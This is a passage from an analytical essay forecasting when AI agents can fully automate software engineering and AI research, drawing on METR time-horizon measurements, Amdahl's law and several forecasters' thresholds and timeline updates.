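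### How long a horizon software automation needs

Cotra's extreme case has the lowest threshold: agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks can make progress on projects of any size. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, agents reach that threshold between October and December 2027 at the faster pace, and in the second half of 2028 at the slower one. If planning a six-month project takes two months, as Cotra guesses, an AI planner needs a 334-hour horizon to succeed half the time. Reaching that horizon takes about 11 months at the faster pace, so agents would become able to plan such projects and carry out the pieces at about the same time.

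Newman set the highest threshold, arguing in Second Thoughts that software engineering won't be fully automated until AIs can handle projects of 100 person-years or more. He calculated that this would take about 16 doublings from the two-hour horizon AIs had at the time. At seven months per doubling, they would reach the threshold at the beginning of 2035. He allowed a few more years for AIs to improve from 50% success to full competence, which moved his estimate to the late 2030s. With a doubling time of four months, his estimate was the early 2030s.

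More than four of those doublings have happened in little over a year, faster than in either of his cases. Repeating his calculation starting from 40 hours gives the mid-2030 and early 2034 dates above. These dates exclude the extra years for full competence.

However, METR's measure doesn't fit Newman's threshold well, because it leaves out work that people can trivially split. If much of a 100-person-year project can be divided into short tasks, agents might complete it long before their measured time horizon reaches 200,000 hours.

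Agents with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would need another three years and five months to reach 200,000 hours at the faster pace, and more than six and a half years at the slower pace. The disagreement about division therefore affects forecasts for the largest projects far more than forecasts for month-long projects.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, set its threshold between the two. The threshold is for an automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would require from three years to one. At the present pace, AI would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner. His median forecast for the automated coder's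 arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

If the 80% horizon doubled steadily every 3.6 months, it would not reach a year until spring 2029. The project's model can give earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up. The amount of speedup depends on the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its true value.

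In a simplified version of the model, suppose the horizon's next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 100 person-years after 26 months, instead of the 44 it would take if the doubling time stayed constant, and grows without limit as month 36 approaches. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches 100 person-years after 80 months. Either change moves the date for a month-long project by only about two weeks. The actual model applies the speedup or slowdown to a measure of computing power and research progress rather than to calendar time, but small changes build up in the same way.

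How easily projects can be divided affects this parameter. If longer projects divide more easily, as Cotra argues, each doubling should be easier than the last. But if larger projects need skills that agents don't learn from smaller ones, as Newman argues, the doublings may not get easier.

Kwa considers the AI Futures Project's model too sensitive to the time horizon. His own model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters instead of 33. The AI Futures Project has since changed its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

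They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. With each doubling, a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it would go on to work two, three and then five times as fast. This method avoids deciding how long a project an agent must complete alone, because the speed-up includes whatever people and agents achieve by dividing the work.

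### When people divide the work

Many programmers already divide projects themselves and give the pieces to agents. They can then produce much more code, but the number of products they finish may not increase as much.

Extra code may go into ideas that nobody releases. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, a reader described teams that can test more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but find good ones about as often as before. Coding is also only part of the work, and the rest may take as long as before.

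Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate how much faster a program runs on parallel processors, shows how the remaining human work limits the gain. If people still do a share s of a project at their old speed and agents do the rest a times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

| Share that people still do | Agents 5 times as fast | Agents 20 times as fast | Agents infinitely fast |
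|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (84 hours of a month-long project) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% (33 hours) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 5% (8 hours) | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

If people still do half the work, even infinitely fast agents can only double the overall speed. If people do 20% of the work and agents do the rest five times as fast as people would, cutting the human share to 5% saves as much time as making the agents 20 times as fast as people.

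The same formula shows how code output can rise much faster than releases. Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind each release. If agents make coding three times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by only 36%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 67%.

Longer horizons should reduce the human share, because people have to specify and review fewer pieces. But in his note for METR, Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to resolve. If 10 two-hour interventions replace 20 one-hour ones, people spend as much time on the project as before.

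When results are easy to check, a better model can save a lot of human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the program's running time gave participants an exact score, which is not available for work such as adding a feature to an online shop.

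A company could become five times as productive by having people divide projects into short tasks for agents and still not have an automated coder. If people do an indispensable 20% of each project, laying them off would stop every project. The company would choose agents over its engineers only if the agents could also do that 20%, though not necessarily as well as the engineers did.

### Research at Anthropic

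The best estimate of the combined effect comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees there between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

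The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

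Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also depends on unreleased models, since the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability with no change in pace before or after it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

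If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work much more than it speeds up overall progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, and that new ideas get harder to find.

For example, suppose that progress is proportional to the square root of research effort when computing power stays the same. To speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would have to multiply research effort by 1.7², or about 2.9. By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do at their old speed could then be at most about 35% of the total. The square root is an assumption, but under any rule with diminishing returns, research effort would have to grow by a larger factor than progress.

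*METR Time Horizons* included a guess that agents would need a time horizon of about six months to double the speed of research at AI companies. Anthropic seems to have come close to that speedup when public models had a horizon of about a week, though it also had stronger models internally. Agents that can't complete a whole project can apparently still help a lot if people divide the work for them.

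AI agents still don't seem able to replace researchers. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) then evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, based on observations from September. It found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely.

Other forecasters expect this to change soon. In March, Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and that this was much more likely within three to five years. After METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much,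 with AI as a plausible cause.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast more sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected this milestone soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

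METR's assessment was the main reason for Lifland and colleagues. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

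This forecast is hard to reconcile with the horizon that Kokotajlo required in April. If doublings continue every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon at the end of 2027 will be about 90 to 130 hours, slightly above the 80 hours in Cotra's extreme case but far below a year. For the forecast to come true, the horizon must grow much faster, or agents must automate research with a horizon of a few weeks, which would probably require them to divide the work well. The horizon may also be a poor guide to what research requires.

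### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The most useful experiment would give the same agents a set of month-long projects with and without an AI planner. By mid-2027, a single agent should succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's, so a planner would have to do much better than that to be worth having. Cotra's position would become much more convincing if it did so on new products, which have no existing program to compare them with, but success on another compiler would add little. It would also fit her view if the time horizon grew faster and faster for agents with a planner but steadily for agents working alone.

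Newman's position implies instead that in 2028, when agents may be completing tasks of one person-year, they would still struggle to keep a large product going for years. Products that agents have maintained for a long time would provide the evidence. If each new feature takes longer than the last and people have to step in to reorganize the system, larger projects need something that agents didn't learn from smaller ones. If agents avoid these problems with only written records to connect their sessions, his threshold is too high.

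The AI Futures Project's forecast is the easiest to check because its date is close. If the forecast is right, programmers and researchers at AI companies will report rapidly growing speed-ups during 2027, and the companies will increasingly let AIs choose projects as well as carry them out. If Anthropic's progress stays at about twice its old rate and projects still stop when the human researchers are away, the forecast was too early.

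If people remain the bottleneck because agents can't take over part of the work, code output will rise much faster than releases. The clearest sign would be that the human hours spent on each finished project hardly fall, even after the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled several times.
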